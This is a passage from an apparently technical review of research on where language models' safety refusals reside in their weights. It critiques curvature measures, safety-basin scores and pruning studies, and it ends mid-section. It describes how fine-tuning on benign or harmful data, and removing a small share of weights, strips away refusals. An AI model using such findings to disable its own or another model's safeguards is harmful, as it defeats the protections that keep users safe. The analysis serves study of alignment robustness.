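| Probability of refusal | Empirical Fisher value | True Fisher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
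| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0099 |

If the probability of refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the empirical value rises 2,500-fold and the true curvature 25-fold. Refusal depends on the same single weight throughout, so its location has not changed. If the probability then falls to 0.01, the empirical value rises further while the true curvature returns to where it started.

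This effect could easily produce the figures that Guo and colleagues report. Raising the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the empirical value a hundredfold, the same drop they found after extra safety training. Lowering the probability from 0.99 to about 0.967 raises the value 11.2 times. The hundredfold drop is especially unsurprising because they took the 100 refusal examples from the same dataset used to train Align-10k. A model trained on those refusals up to five times should give them very high probability.

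Liu and Chang describe the same problem in image classifiers. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), they show that the Fisher value of a weight in the output layer is the average of

(p − y)² × (∂z/∂w)²

Here p is the predicted probability of a class, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, z is the class's raw score, and w is the weight. When the classifier is confident and correct, the first factor is nearly zero, so even the weights most important to the answer appear unimportant.

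This formula also shows that, for a single prediction with two outcomes, a change in confidence alone would multiply the Fisher values in every layer by the same factor, because the error p − y is the same for all layers. But Guo and colleagues found that the values fell in the middle layers and rose at the end of the network. If the two-outcome example is a good guide, the second factor, the score's sensitivity to the weights, must have changed differently in different layers.

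Real refusals are more complicated because they contain many tokens, each with thousands of possible alternatives. Fine-tuning might make the first word of a refusal less certain and the later words more certain, and these words might depend on different layers. The gradient for the last down-projection also grows with the activations that enter it, so larger activations could raise its Fisher value. The opposite changes are good evidence that fine-tuning affected the layers differently, but they do not show that the last layer contains the refusal mechanism.

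Using the true Fisher matrix would remove much of the ambiguity. Kunstner and colleagues note that estimating it by sampling one answer per prompt from the model takes the same amount of computation as the empirical version. The measurement should also use harmful requests that are absent from the safety training data.

Guo and colleagues also tested LoRA and ASAM, two training methods they expected to limit sharpness near the output. ASAM favours weight settings where small changes hardly raise the loss. With 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's Align-10k reached a harmful response rate of 11.0% under LoRA and 42.1% under ASAM, compared with 59.6% under ordinary full fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 31.2%, 49.4% and 67.6%.

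The paper does not report how either method affected the curvature. LoRA also kept the MMLU score at 65.3% after 100 examples, so it may have protected refusals by changing the model less.

### Reading and replacing activations

Guo and colleagues next examined what the Llama model computes just before it writes the first token of its answer. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations after each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. They then subtracted the highest score in a list of compliant tokens from the highest score in a list of refusing tokens, which gives a version of the refusal margin for each layer.

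In Align-10k, the refusal score rose above the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and further. Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but the compliance signal now overrides it.

A rising refusal score is only modest evidence of that. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the refusal score could rise just because scores in general rise. Comparing it with the scores of unrelated words would show whether it rose more than they did.

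For a causal test, they copied activations from one model into the other, a method called activation patching. They ran the same harmful request through both models, replaced the recipient's activations after one layer with the donor's, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the effect as

effect = (patched margin − recipient's margin) / (donor's margin − recipient's margin)

An effect of 100% means that the patch transferred the whole difference between the models. For patches from Align-10k into the fine-tuned model, the effect increased with depth and reached 96.9% at the final layer. Patching the final layer in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model into Align-10k, made the refusal margin negative.

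The 96.9% effect is close to what the method guarantees. Only a rescaling step and the output matrix come between the final layer and the token scores. If fine-tuning had left both unchanged, copying the donor's final activations would reproduce the donor's scores exactly, for an effect of 100%, wherever in the network the damage was. For example, a patch after layer 32 would restore the entire margin even if fine-tuning had altered only layer 5.

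The growth of the effect with depth is more informative, but it also depends on the patching method. Guo and colleagues replaced the activations only at the position where the answer begins. After a patch in a middle layer, attention in the later layers can still bring in information from the fine-tuned model's processing of the request. A patch near the last layer leaves fewer layers where this can happen, so its effect could be larger even if fine-tuning had not changed the late layers at all.

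Moving weights instead of activations between the models would test directly where the damage is. One could put Align-10k's last down-projection into the fine-tuned model and count refusals, then do the same with the down-projection from a middle layer. If only the last-layer swap restored refusals, that would be strong evidence that the damage was in the last layer. Guo and colleagues report no such test.

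### How fine-tuning could drift into sensitive directions

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even if its first step does not work against refusals. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. Training Llama's Align-10k on them still led to a harmful response rate of 54.6%, compared with 63.4% for random examples. Low-conflict examples chosen by a different method led to a rate of 70.6%, higher than for random examples.

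Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how this might happen. They measure damage as the KL divergence between the safe model's answers and the fine-tuned model's, which is about ½ΔᵀFΔ for small changes. Let P be the projection onto the few directions in which the Fisher matrix F is largest, and let g now be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. Their "Alignment Instability Condition" has three parts:

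1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. The Fisher eigenvalue is at least λ in each of these, and all the others add up to very little.
2. The first fine-tuning step almost avoids those directions, so ‖Pg‖ is at most a small number ε.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, so ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ is at least γ.

The matrix ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and (∇g)g gives the rate at which the direction of training changes. Springer and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a smooth path that always follows the steepest descent. After a short time t, the displacement is

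θ(t) − θ(0) ≈ −tg + ½t²(∇g)g

The second condition makes the −tg term almost disappear in the sensitive directions. The ½t² term remains, so the model moves along those directions by a distance proportional to t². Damage grows with the square of that distance, so it is proportional to t⁴.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at zero, and its log-odds of refusal are z₀ − a, so only a affects safety. The fine-tuning loss is −b − ab, so its initial slope is entirely along b. But as b grows, so does the slope along a. After a short time t, b is about t and a is about ½t². The damage is then about p(1 − p)t⁴/8, where p is the initial probability of refusal, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

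### Problems with the proof

The published proof does not establish this law in general. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ omits a remainder that can be as large as a constant, C, times ‖Δ‖³. Along the path, ‖Δ‖ is roughly proportional to t, so the remainder can be of order t³. With C rescaled to absorb the speed of movement, and with ε equal to zero, the lower bound on the damage is then roughly

γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³

This lower bound is negative whenever t is less than 8C/γ². Damage cannot be negative, so the bound gives no information at the small values of t for which the approximations hold. The appendix nevertheless concludes that the damage is at least proportional to t⁴.

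The gap matters because all three conditions can hold even when fine-tuning does no damage. We can keep the same two weights and fine-tuning loss but change the log-odds of refusal to z₀ − a − ½a² + ½b². At the start, the slope of the log-odds is still −1 along a and zero along b, so the Fisher matrix is unchanged and all three conditions hold with the same γ. Steepest descent gives a = cosh t − 1 and b = sinh t. Along this path, a + ½a² always equals ½b², so the log-odds never change and the damage is exactly zero.

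The theorem therefore needs another assumption, for instance that movement outside the sensitive directions has no second-order effect on refusals. Exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence in a real model, so damage of order t⁴ is still plausible when the initial overlap is zero. If the overlap is small but not zero, the earliest damage can grow as t².

The main text also counts the factor λ twice. Its lower bound on the damage is proportional to λγ²t⁴, but γ already includes the Fisher matrix through F^½. In the first two-weight example, doubling the Fisher value doubles the damage, while the published formula implies it quadruples. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, which has the correct dependence on γ.

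Another appendix allows the sensitive directions to rotate during training. This subtracts ρt² from the distance moved into them, where ρ depends on how fast they rotate. The correction has the same order as the drift, ½γt², although Springer and colleagues describe it as minor. The bound stays positive only if γ is more than 2ρ, whereas they require only that it be more than ρ.

They also did not measure γ in a language model, because they think calculating it would take too much compute. Their experiments therefore do not test whether curvature steers fine-tuning into the sensitive directions, or whether damage grows as t⁴.

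### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition and a simpler measure of overlap, using Qwen3 1.7B and Llama-3.2 3B. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers for each weight matrix and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues fell steeply for every kind of weight matrix. But with 100 examples, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues could be above zero, and Springer and colleagues show no comparison with answers unrelated to safety. Guo and colleagues found that SciQ curvature is also concentrated in a few directions, but less so.

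The overlap score is δᵀFδ, where δ is the compressed change in a weight matrix after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues compared the scores for seven datasets with the harmfulness of the resulting models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 using the models' responses to 520 AdvBench requests.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
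| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School arithmetic | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

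Under full fine-tuning, the bad advice and the openly harmful answers had much higher overlap scores than the ordinary benign datasets. The selected Alpaca set consists of 100 harmless-looking examples that other researchers had chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Training on it made both models far more harmful, but its overlap scores did not clearly differ from those of benign data. This limits the score's usefulness, because the selected Alpaca set is the dataset most relevant to why fine-tuning on benign data can make a model harmful.

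School arithmetic also fits the overlap score poorly. Full fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, though Springer and colleagues describe the overlap of the benign datasets as substantially lower. The overlap score seems to have distinguished between kinds of data better than it predicted harm.

It is also unclear how much of the score's success comes from the direction of the weight change rather than its size. The formula does not divide by the size of the change, so doubling the change quadruples the score. Datasets that moved the model further would score higher even if they moved it in equally harmless directions. Dividing by ‖δ‖² would separate the effect of direction from that of size.

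Under LoRA, the score did not track harmfulness in the same way. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix less reliable. They also suggest that a score without the steering term may be inadequate for LoRA. The overlap evidence therefore does not extend to most of Bach and colleagues' results, which used LoRA. Two of the Llama LoRA runs ended slightly below the original harmfulness of 1.11, which contradicts Springer and colleagues' statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

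### Curvature in the direction of training

The Pythia-70M experiments in *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* come closer to measuring how much curvature contributes to forgetting. The researchers fine-tuned the model on fine-tuning and pretraining data mixed in different proportions, then trained it on pretraining data alone, which tends to undo the fine-tuning. At each step of this reversal, they split the change in the fine-tuning loss into the slope and curvature terms of the Taylor expansion.

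The curvature term mattered more when the original mixture contained a higher proportion of fine-tuning data. The extra curvature lay along the direction in which the reversal moved the weights. Curvature in that direction is more relevant to forgetting than a top eigenvalue, because training may never move the weights along the corresponding eigenvector.

However, Pythia-70M has less than a hundredth as many weights as Llama-3.1 8B, and the experiments did not measure refusals. Their curvature term also differs from Springer and colleagues' steering effect. The curvature term describes how the loss on the old behaviour curves along a step, whereas γ depends on how the new training loss bends the path.

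### Is safety sharp or flat?

Springer and colleagues describe safety as concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, while Guo and colleagues found that safety training makes the curvature flatter. These can both be true. If three eigenvalues fall from 100, 1 and 1 to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, the curvature is a hundred times lower but just as concentrated. Springer and colleagues did not compare models before and after safety training, so their measurements don't conflict with an overall drop in curvature.

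The difference matters more for the theory, because if damage is proportional to curvature, a hundredfold reduction in curvature should make the same small displacement a hundred times less damaging. The Pythia-70M result also seems to suggest the opposite, since training on a higher proportion of new data made the new behaviour sharper, and Guo and colleagues created Align-10k by training on safety data alone.

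One explanation is that Align-10k is flat mostly because of its confidence. In the two-outcome example, raising the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the empirical Fisher value a hundred times smaller. The log-odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6, so fine-tuning has to lower them by only about twice as much to bring the probability to one half. The loss surface can be very flat around the model's current weights and become steep a short distance away.

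Guo and colleagues' results fit a modest gain of this kind better than a hundredfold gain. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's harmful response rate was 59.6% for the Align-10k version and 75.4% for the original chat model. A third version, trained on only 256 extra safety examples, reached 85.7%, although its rate had also started at zero.

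## Safety basins: neighbourhoods of safe weight settings

Researchers change a model's weights in steps and count the harmful answers at each step. This directly measures how far the weights can move before the model stops refusing harmful requests, which curvature at one point in parameter space doesn't show.

Let S(θ) be the harmful response rate of a model with weights θ, and take a threshold of, say, 5%. The safety basin around a safe model θ₀ is the set

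B = {θ : S(θ) ≤ 5%, with an unbroken path of such settings from θ to θ₀}

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this form. It is a companion paper by four of the five researchers who developed the restoration method. The path condition excludes safe models reachable only through unsafe settings.

A safety basin need not correspond to any particular part of the network. In the earlier example, a model refuses only within a fixed distance, R, of its original weights. Suppose fine-tuning changes every weight by the same amount and moves the model to a distance of 1.01R, where it stops refusing. Restoring any 2% of the weights to their original values cuts the squared distance by 2%, which is just enough to bring the model back within R. The basin therefore has a sharp edge, and restoring a few weights makes the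 model refuse again, even though every weight contributes equally to safety.

### Random perturbations

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the idea of a safety basin in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They perturbed the weights of four chat models (Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) along a random direction, scaled in each layer to the length of that layer's weights. They multiplied this direction by a coefficient α, which they varied from −0.5 to 0.5, so an α of 0.1 changes each layer by 10% of its length. They gave each perturbed model 80 AdvBench requests and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

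All four models stayed about as safe as before for some distance from their original weights, then abruptly stopped refusing. In one example, Llama-2 refused to write a tutorial on creating viruses at α = 0 and α = 0.25, but began a fluent one at α = −0.25. At α = 0.5 and −0.5 it produced gibberish, which the phrase test counts as harmful, so the outer parts of these plots partly show broken language. The edge of the basin seems to be a real loss of refusals, because Llama-2's answers to ordinary questions stayed fluent until α passed about ±0.4.

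Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples and saved the weights after each of five passes. The saved models, plotted along the line from the first model to the last, moved steadily away from the start and out of the basin. The final harmful response rate was 95.4%. When the researchers mixed in 100 safe examples, the rate stayed at 0.2%.

They conclude that a model remains safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin. This is true by definition if the basin is the set of safe settings. The claim becomes a prediction only if someone locates the basin's edge beforehand, for instance along random directions. Distances measured in Qwen suggest that this predictive version is false.

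### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues summarise a basin with a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)], over α between −0.5 and 0.5 where S(α) < 100

S(α) is the harmful response rate in percent. The score is averaged over three random directions, and a higher score means a safer neighbourhood. Because the formula excludes points where every answer is harmful, the score can completely fail to reflect the basin's width, as the invented examples below show.

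| Harmful response rate | VISAGE | Average without the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% up to ±0.1, 100% beyond | 100 | 20 |
| 0% up to ±0.4, 100% beyond | 100 | 80 |
| 0% up to ±0.4, 90% beyond | 82 | 82 |

The narrowest basin gets a perfect score, and the basin in the last row loses 18 points because it is slightly safer outside its edge. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest developing a separate measure of width, but *Continual Safety Alignment* treats VISAGE as a measure of volume. If some programs apply the exclusion and others don't, scores from different papers may not be comparable.

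VISAGE is meant to predict how well a model will withstand fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak. Llama-2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3, and after training on ten harmful examples their harmful response rates were 85.2% and 89.2%. That is a small difference between only two models. Vicuna's score is 77.4 in another table of the same paper, so a gap of a few points between scores may be noise.

The score, and therefore the basin, depends on the prompts and the judge as well as the weights. Removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the score of an earlier Mistral model from 74.1 to 20.8. Jailbreak prompts can also make the original weights less safe than some nearby settings. Four of six published jailbreaks worked on the unperturbed Llama-2, but some slightly perturbed versions resisted them better.

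### Is the shape special to safety?

Peng and colleagues also tested Llama-2's knowledge of algebra, US history and US foreign policy while moving its weights along one random direction. The scores changed gradually, and two of them peaked slightly away from the original weights. The researchers took this as confirmation that the basin shape is "unique to the safety of LLM".

Chen and colleagues also found basins for general knowledge, arithmetic and coding. In Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the safety basin was about as wide as the general knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In an 8B Mistral model, the safety basin was much narrower than the general knowledge basin. Basins for all these abilities grew with model size. The smallest Qwen model (0.5B) had hardly any, and the 32B model's basins were nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's.

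Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They counted correct generated answers, but they say Peng and colleagues' capability test used likelihoods, which change smoothly.

Counting answers can make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a model's refusal margin starts at 4.5 and falls by 0.15 for every 1% change in the weights. If the model always picks the likelier opening, it refuses until the change reaches 30% and complies from then on. A plot of its refusal rate would stay flat and then drop suddenly, although the margin fell steadily. Chen and colleagues argue that counting doesn't fully explain the basin's sharp edge, because the wording of answers often changes inside the basin while the answers stay correct. But a judge that accepts many wordings also applies a threshold.

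These results weaken any argument that the basin's shape is evidence of a special structure for safety. Bach and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues for the finding that safety-relevant behaviours occupy "distinct, resilient regions in the loss landscape". But Peng and colleagues measured refusals at weight settings around whole models. They did not map the loss on harmful texts or show that safety is separate from other abilities. Arithmetic and coding appear to have resilient regions of the same kind.

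### A guarantee for very small changes

Chen and colleagues also define basins using Gaussian noise, which adds an independent, normally distributed random number to every weight. A model has a σ-basin if noise with standard deviation σ lowers its average score by no more than a chosen tolerance. For Qwen 2.5 7B on AdvBench, they use σ = 0.003 and report that at least 90% of answers remain safe.

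This definition leads to a guarantee that covers any kind of fine-tuning. If p is the share of safe answers before fine-tuning and Δ is the displacement, then

safe share after fine-tuning ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and both shares are averages over the noise. Adding noise turns each model into a cloud of nearby models. If the centres of two clouds are much closer than σ, the clouds contain nearly the same models, so their average safety cannot differ much. The formula is for the worst case, in which all the unsafe models lie on the side that fine-tuning moves towards.

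With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guarantee soon runs out:

| Distance moved | Guaranteed share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.071 | about 0% |

Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region, but with these values almost nothing is guaranteed within it. The shortest fine-tuning run they measured moved the weights by 0.071. In addition, the guarantee applies to a model with noise added, not to the fine-tuned model itself.

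The value of σ is also uncertain. An appendix gives 0.03 for the same calculation, while elsewhere Chen and colleagues report a perfect safety score only up to a noise level of 0.001. Using 0.03 would make the distances in the table ten times larger, but still far short of the 3.14 for their Alpaca run.

### Unsafe models inside the radius

Noise of 0.003 on each of seven billion weights has a total length of 0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹), or about 251. Chen and colleagues treat this length as the size of Qwen's basin and compare it with the distances between real models.

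| Change from the Qwen 2.5 7B chat model | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random noise, σ = 0.003 | 251 |
| Official fine-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench data | 0.071 |

They conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin and so preserves earlier abilities. But the base model, which has had no safety training, is only about a tenth of this radius away from the chat model. The model fine-tuned on AdvBench is also within the radius, and Chen and colleagues report that ten steps of such training destroyed the refusals. A ball of radius 251 around the chat model therefore contains unsafe models, some very close to its centre, so the true basin must be extremely narrow in some directions.

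### Why random directions miss the narrow ones

Suppose that refusals depend on movement within a subspace of k dimensions, out of n in total. Let u be a random direction of length one, and let P be the projection onto the subspace. The squares of u's n coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n. If k of the axes span the subspace, then

average of ‖Pu‖² = k/n

The typical overlap is therefore about √(k/n). For ten sensitive directions and eight billion weights, it is about 0.000035. A small k is plausible because *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that the safety gradient has a low-rank structure.

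The same calculation explains the distances in Qwen. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 has a total length of 251, but it moves the weights only about 0.003 × √10, or 0.0095, within any ten given directions. If the AdvBench displacement lay entirely within those directions, it would move the weights 0.071 along them, over seven times as far. The noise would then do less damage, although it is about 3,500 times as long.

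Testing more random directions would hardly help, because the chance that one has an overlap of even 0.1 with the ten-dimensional subspace is less than one in 10 to the power of 17 million. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right that over 90% of directions are safe at a noise level of 0.01, but their result doesn't show whether the directions that training follows are safe. Peng and colleagues recognised this problem, so they plotted harmful fine-tuning along the line between the first and last models. The curvature slices discussed earlier have a similar limitation.

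Directions taken from actual training are better evidence on whether safety is separate. In Qwen, Chen and colleagues found that moving along the AdvBench direction destroyed safety but left arithmetic, coding and general knowledge intact, whereas the worst direction destroyed every ability. Refusals can therefore change without much effect on other abilities, which fits the idea of a safety subspace. We would also expect this from training on any narrow behaviour. A model trained to answer in French would stop answering in English and might still do arithmetic just as well. The AdvBench direction comes from training on harmful data, but the Alpaca direction was also more damaging than random ones, so harmless training does not simply avoid the sensitive directions.

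### The alignment direction

*AsFT* compares the alignment direction, which runs from an unaligned model's weights to an aligned model's, with the direction of fine-tuning on harmful data. The table shows how far, in relative units, the weights of three chat models could move along each direction before the models became unsafe.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
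| Llama-2 7B | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

This is good evidence that the basin is lopsided. But *AsFT* also treats movement perpendicular to the alignment direction as dangerous in general. Random directions are almost exactly perpendicular to it, and Peng and colleagues' models stayed safe after fairly large steps along them, so only some perpendicular directions can be dangerous.

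The cosines reported in *AsFT* do not support the broader claim either. The average cosine with the alignment direction was 0.00063 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones, which *AsFT* takes as a sign that harmful directions are unusually close to a right angle with it. But the random baseline is much too high. The expected cosine for independent random directions is about 0.00001 in seven billion dimensions, and only 0.0002 even within a single matrix of 4,096 rows and columns. Compared with the full-space value, harmful directions overlap with the alignment direction about 60 times more than expected by chance, though the overlap is still tiny.

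A model's position along the safety direction also seems to affect how much fine-tuning it can withstand. *LoX* (2025) plots the harmful response rate of an aligned Llama-2 7B model as its weights vary along the safety direction and the average direction of fine-tuning. The model sat in a narrow valley of low harmful response rates, and training on Alpaca could move it out. Moving the model further along the safety direction took it to a flatter region, where the same kind of training did less damage to its safety.

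### VISAGE after restoration

Bach and colleagues measured VISAGE for four fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. Vaccine and SaLoRA are existing methods for protecting safety.

| Version | Harmful response rate | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| After Bach and colleagues' restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

Part of the 35-point gap between plain LoRA and the restored model may reflect how safe each was before perturbation, since their harmful response rates already differed by 23 points. SaLoRA is a more informative comparison because it was nearly as safe as the restored model before perturbation but still scored 24 points lower. Restoration therefore seems to make refusals more robust to random noise.

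Bach and colleagues give no score for the original model here. Their *Continual Safety Alignment* reports 78.5 for the original Qwen and 57.0 after fine-tuning on 3,000 random Dolly examples. Its experiments used different training settings and averaged over 100 directions, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The original Qwen's score still suggests that the restored model, at 56.1, had not regained all of its former robustness.

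*Continual Safety Alignment* describes some training data as narrowing the basin, but a lower score can mean that the model has moved closer to an edge, even if the basin is as wide as before. If the safe settings run from −0.3 to 0.3, moving a model from 0 to 0.2 cuts its distance to the nearest edge from 0.3 to 0.1.

The scores are weak evidence that safety is separate from ordinary tasks, because a model can move away from the edge of a basin whether or not the two share weights. Restoration also shrinks the LoRA weights, which might raise VISAGE by itself. One could test this by shrinking the plain LoRA weights by the same amount, without using harmful examples, and measuring VISAGE again. Testing arithmetic along the same random directions would show whether restoration made the whole model more robust or only its refusals.

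## Searching for safety weights and safety subspaces

Other researchers have looked directly for the weights or directions that refusals depend on, which the basin experiments don't identify. Their results are relevant to the two meanings of "region" that matter most for Bach and colleagues' conclusion, the weight set and the subspace.

### Scoring weights for safety and for utility

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made the first strong case for a small set of safety weights. The experiments used the chat versions of Llama-2 7B and 13B and two sets of texts. The safety set paired harmful AdvBench requests with refusals written by Llama-2, and the utility set contained ordinary Alpaca instructions and answers.

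They scored each weight, w, in two ways. The first score, SNIP, is

SNIP(w) = average of |w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the loss on the response. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so this product is the Taylor expansion's estimate of how much the loss would change. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01.

The second score, Wanda, needs no gradient:

Wanda(w) = |w| × ‖x‖

Here x is the list of activations that the weight multiplies, one for each response token. A weight scores highly if it is large and usually receives large inputs.

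A weight can score highly on refusals without being specific to safety, because a model has to process the meaning of a request before it can refuse it. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, Llama-2 7B stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six multiple-choice and yes/no tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, slightly below the 0.375 or so expected from guessing.

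They therefore subtracted the weights that also matter for ordinary instructions:

S(p, q) = (top q% by safety score) − (top p% by utility score)

They ranked the weights separately within each row of each matrix, so every row contributes the same share of candidates before the subtraction. This makes the method poorly suited to detecting whether safety is concentrated in a few layers. The approach is still in use; *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026), for example, combines the Wanda score with the same subtraction.

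### What removing the weights did

Removing less than 3% of Llama-2 7B's weights, chosen by SNIP and the subtraction, raised the harmful response rate from zero to nearly 100% on 100 AdvBench requests. Accuracy on the six tests stayed above 0.5. If an attacker also manipulated the prompt or the sampling of answers, removing less than 1% of the weights was enough.

This is good evidence that refusals depend on these weights more than other abilities do, but the separation is less complete than it sounds. A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.50 would remove about 40% of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also tried many values of p and q and plotted the best trade-offs, which probably makes the result look slightly better than a fresh test would. They counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, so incoherent answers could have inflated the rate of harmful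 answers.

Their experiment on directions gives a cleaner result. For each matrix W, they found the output directions that carry most of the layer's response on refusals, and likewise for ordinary answers. Let Πˢ and Πᵘ be the projections onto these two sets of directions. They then subtracted

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

which removes the part of W that matters for refusals and lies at right angles to the directions that matter for ordinary answers. In one setting, they used the top six safety directions and protected the top 96 utility directions, out of 4,096. The harmful response rate rose to 71%, while accuracy stayed at 0.58. The tests of accuracy don't require the model to write long answers, so they could miss some damage. Even so, a few directions per matrix seem to affect refusals much more than general knowledge.

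Wei and colleagues also tried a more familiar way of finding safety components, training classifiers to tell harmful from harmless requests using the output of single attention heads. The classifiers for more than half of the heads were over 95% accurate. Yet removing the heads with the best classifiers broke refusals less selectively than removing the weights chosen by the subtraction. Many heads therefore carry information about harmfulness that refusals may not depend on, which is one reason to be cautious about Cao and colleagues' finding that this information survives fine-tuning.

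### Freezing the weights did not preserve refusals

If fine-tuning removes refusals by altering the safety weights, freezing those weights should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on a few Alpaca examples while freezing different shares of the weights, starting with those that scored highest for safety.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
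|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The entries are harmful response rates. Freezing helped after ten examples but hardly at all after 100, even when it covered two thirds of the network.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original mechanism. If so, the safety weights would remain intact but no longer determine the answer, much as Bach and colleagues propose. But preserving these weights may do little to keep the model safe, since it complied with 89% of harmful requests.

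The same result could arise without any new pathway. Suppose that refusals depend on a single direction spread evenly over all the weights. Freezing 67% of the weights leaves 33% of the direction's squared length, so a step of the same size along the remaining part of the direction is 57% (√0.33) as effective. Fine-tuning would have to move the model about 1.7 times as far to do the same damage. Freezing would therefore slow the loss of refusals without stopping it, which is roughly what the table shows.

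*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) notes, however, that other groups have reported preserving safety by freezing the components selected by their search methods, SafeNeuron and SafeLayer.

### Do different datasets lead to the same weights?

Li and colleagues propose three criteria for a useful safety region:

- **Reliability:** changing the region changes how the model responds to harmful requests.
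- **Locality:** changing it leaves other abilities alone.
- **Convergent identifiability:** different safety datasets lead to the same region.

Earlier studies had mostly tested the first two. To test the third, Li and colleagues ran each of four existing search methods on ten datasets. For each method, they measured overlap as intersection over union, which is the number of components that all ten searches selected divided by the number that at least one selected. The score is 1 if the ten sets are identical and 0 if no component appears in all of them.

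SNIP and Wanda, which Li and colleagues treat as one method, select single weights. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a matrix, NLSR selects entries in LoRA matrices, and SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers. Excluding SafeLayer, overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72 in every case except NLSR on Mistral 7B, where it was 0.01.

They then removed the components that the same method selected using ordinary instructions, which lowered the overlap in every case. The table shows one example for each score. The SNIP and Wanda examples use the top 1% of weights for safety and the top 2% for utility.

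| Method | Model | Overlap | Overlap without utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Llama-2 7B | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Wanda | Llama-2 7B | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| SafeNeuron | Llama-2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| NLSR | Llama-3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |

SafeLayer has two stages, and Li and colleagues got consistent results only from the first. That stage looks for the layers where activations for harmful and harmless requests begin to differ, and these layers were similar for all ten datasets. The second stage scales the weights in candidate layers and counts how often the model wrongly refuses harmless requests such as "How to kill a Python process?". Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published refusal counts, and the upper edge of the region changed with the set of requests they used. The original code for counting refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge. Its judgments closely matched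 a human rater's, but a difference in judging could still explain part of the failed replication.

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not identify a stable region that is independent of the dataset. They add that this finding concerns the methods' consistency and does not refute the evidence that the methods work in particular settings.

### The overlap is far above chance

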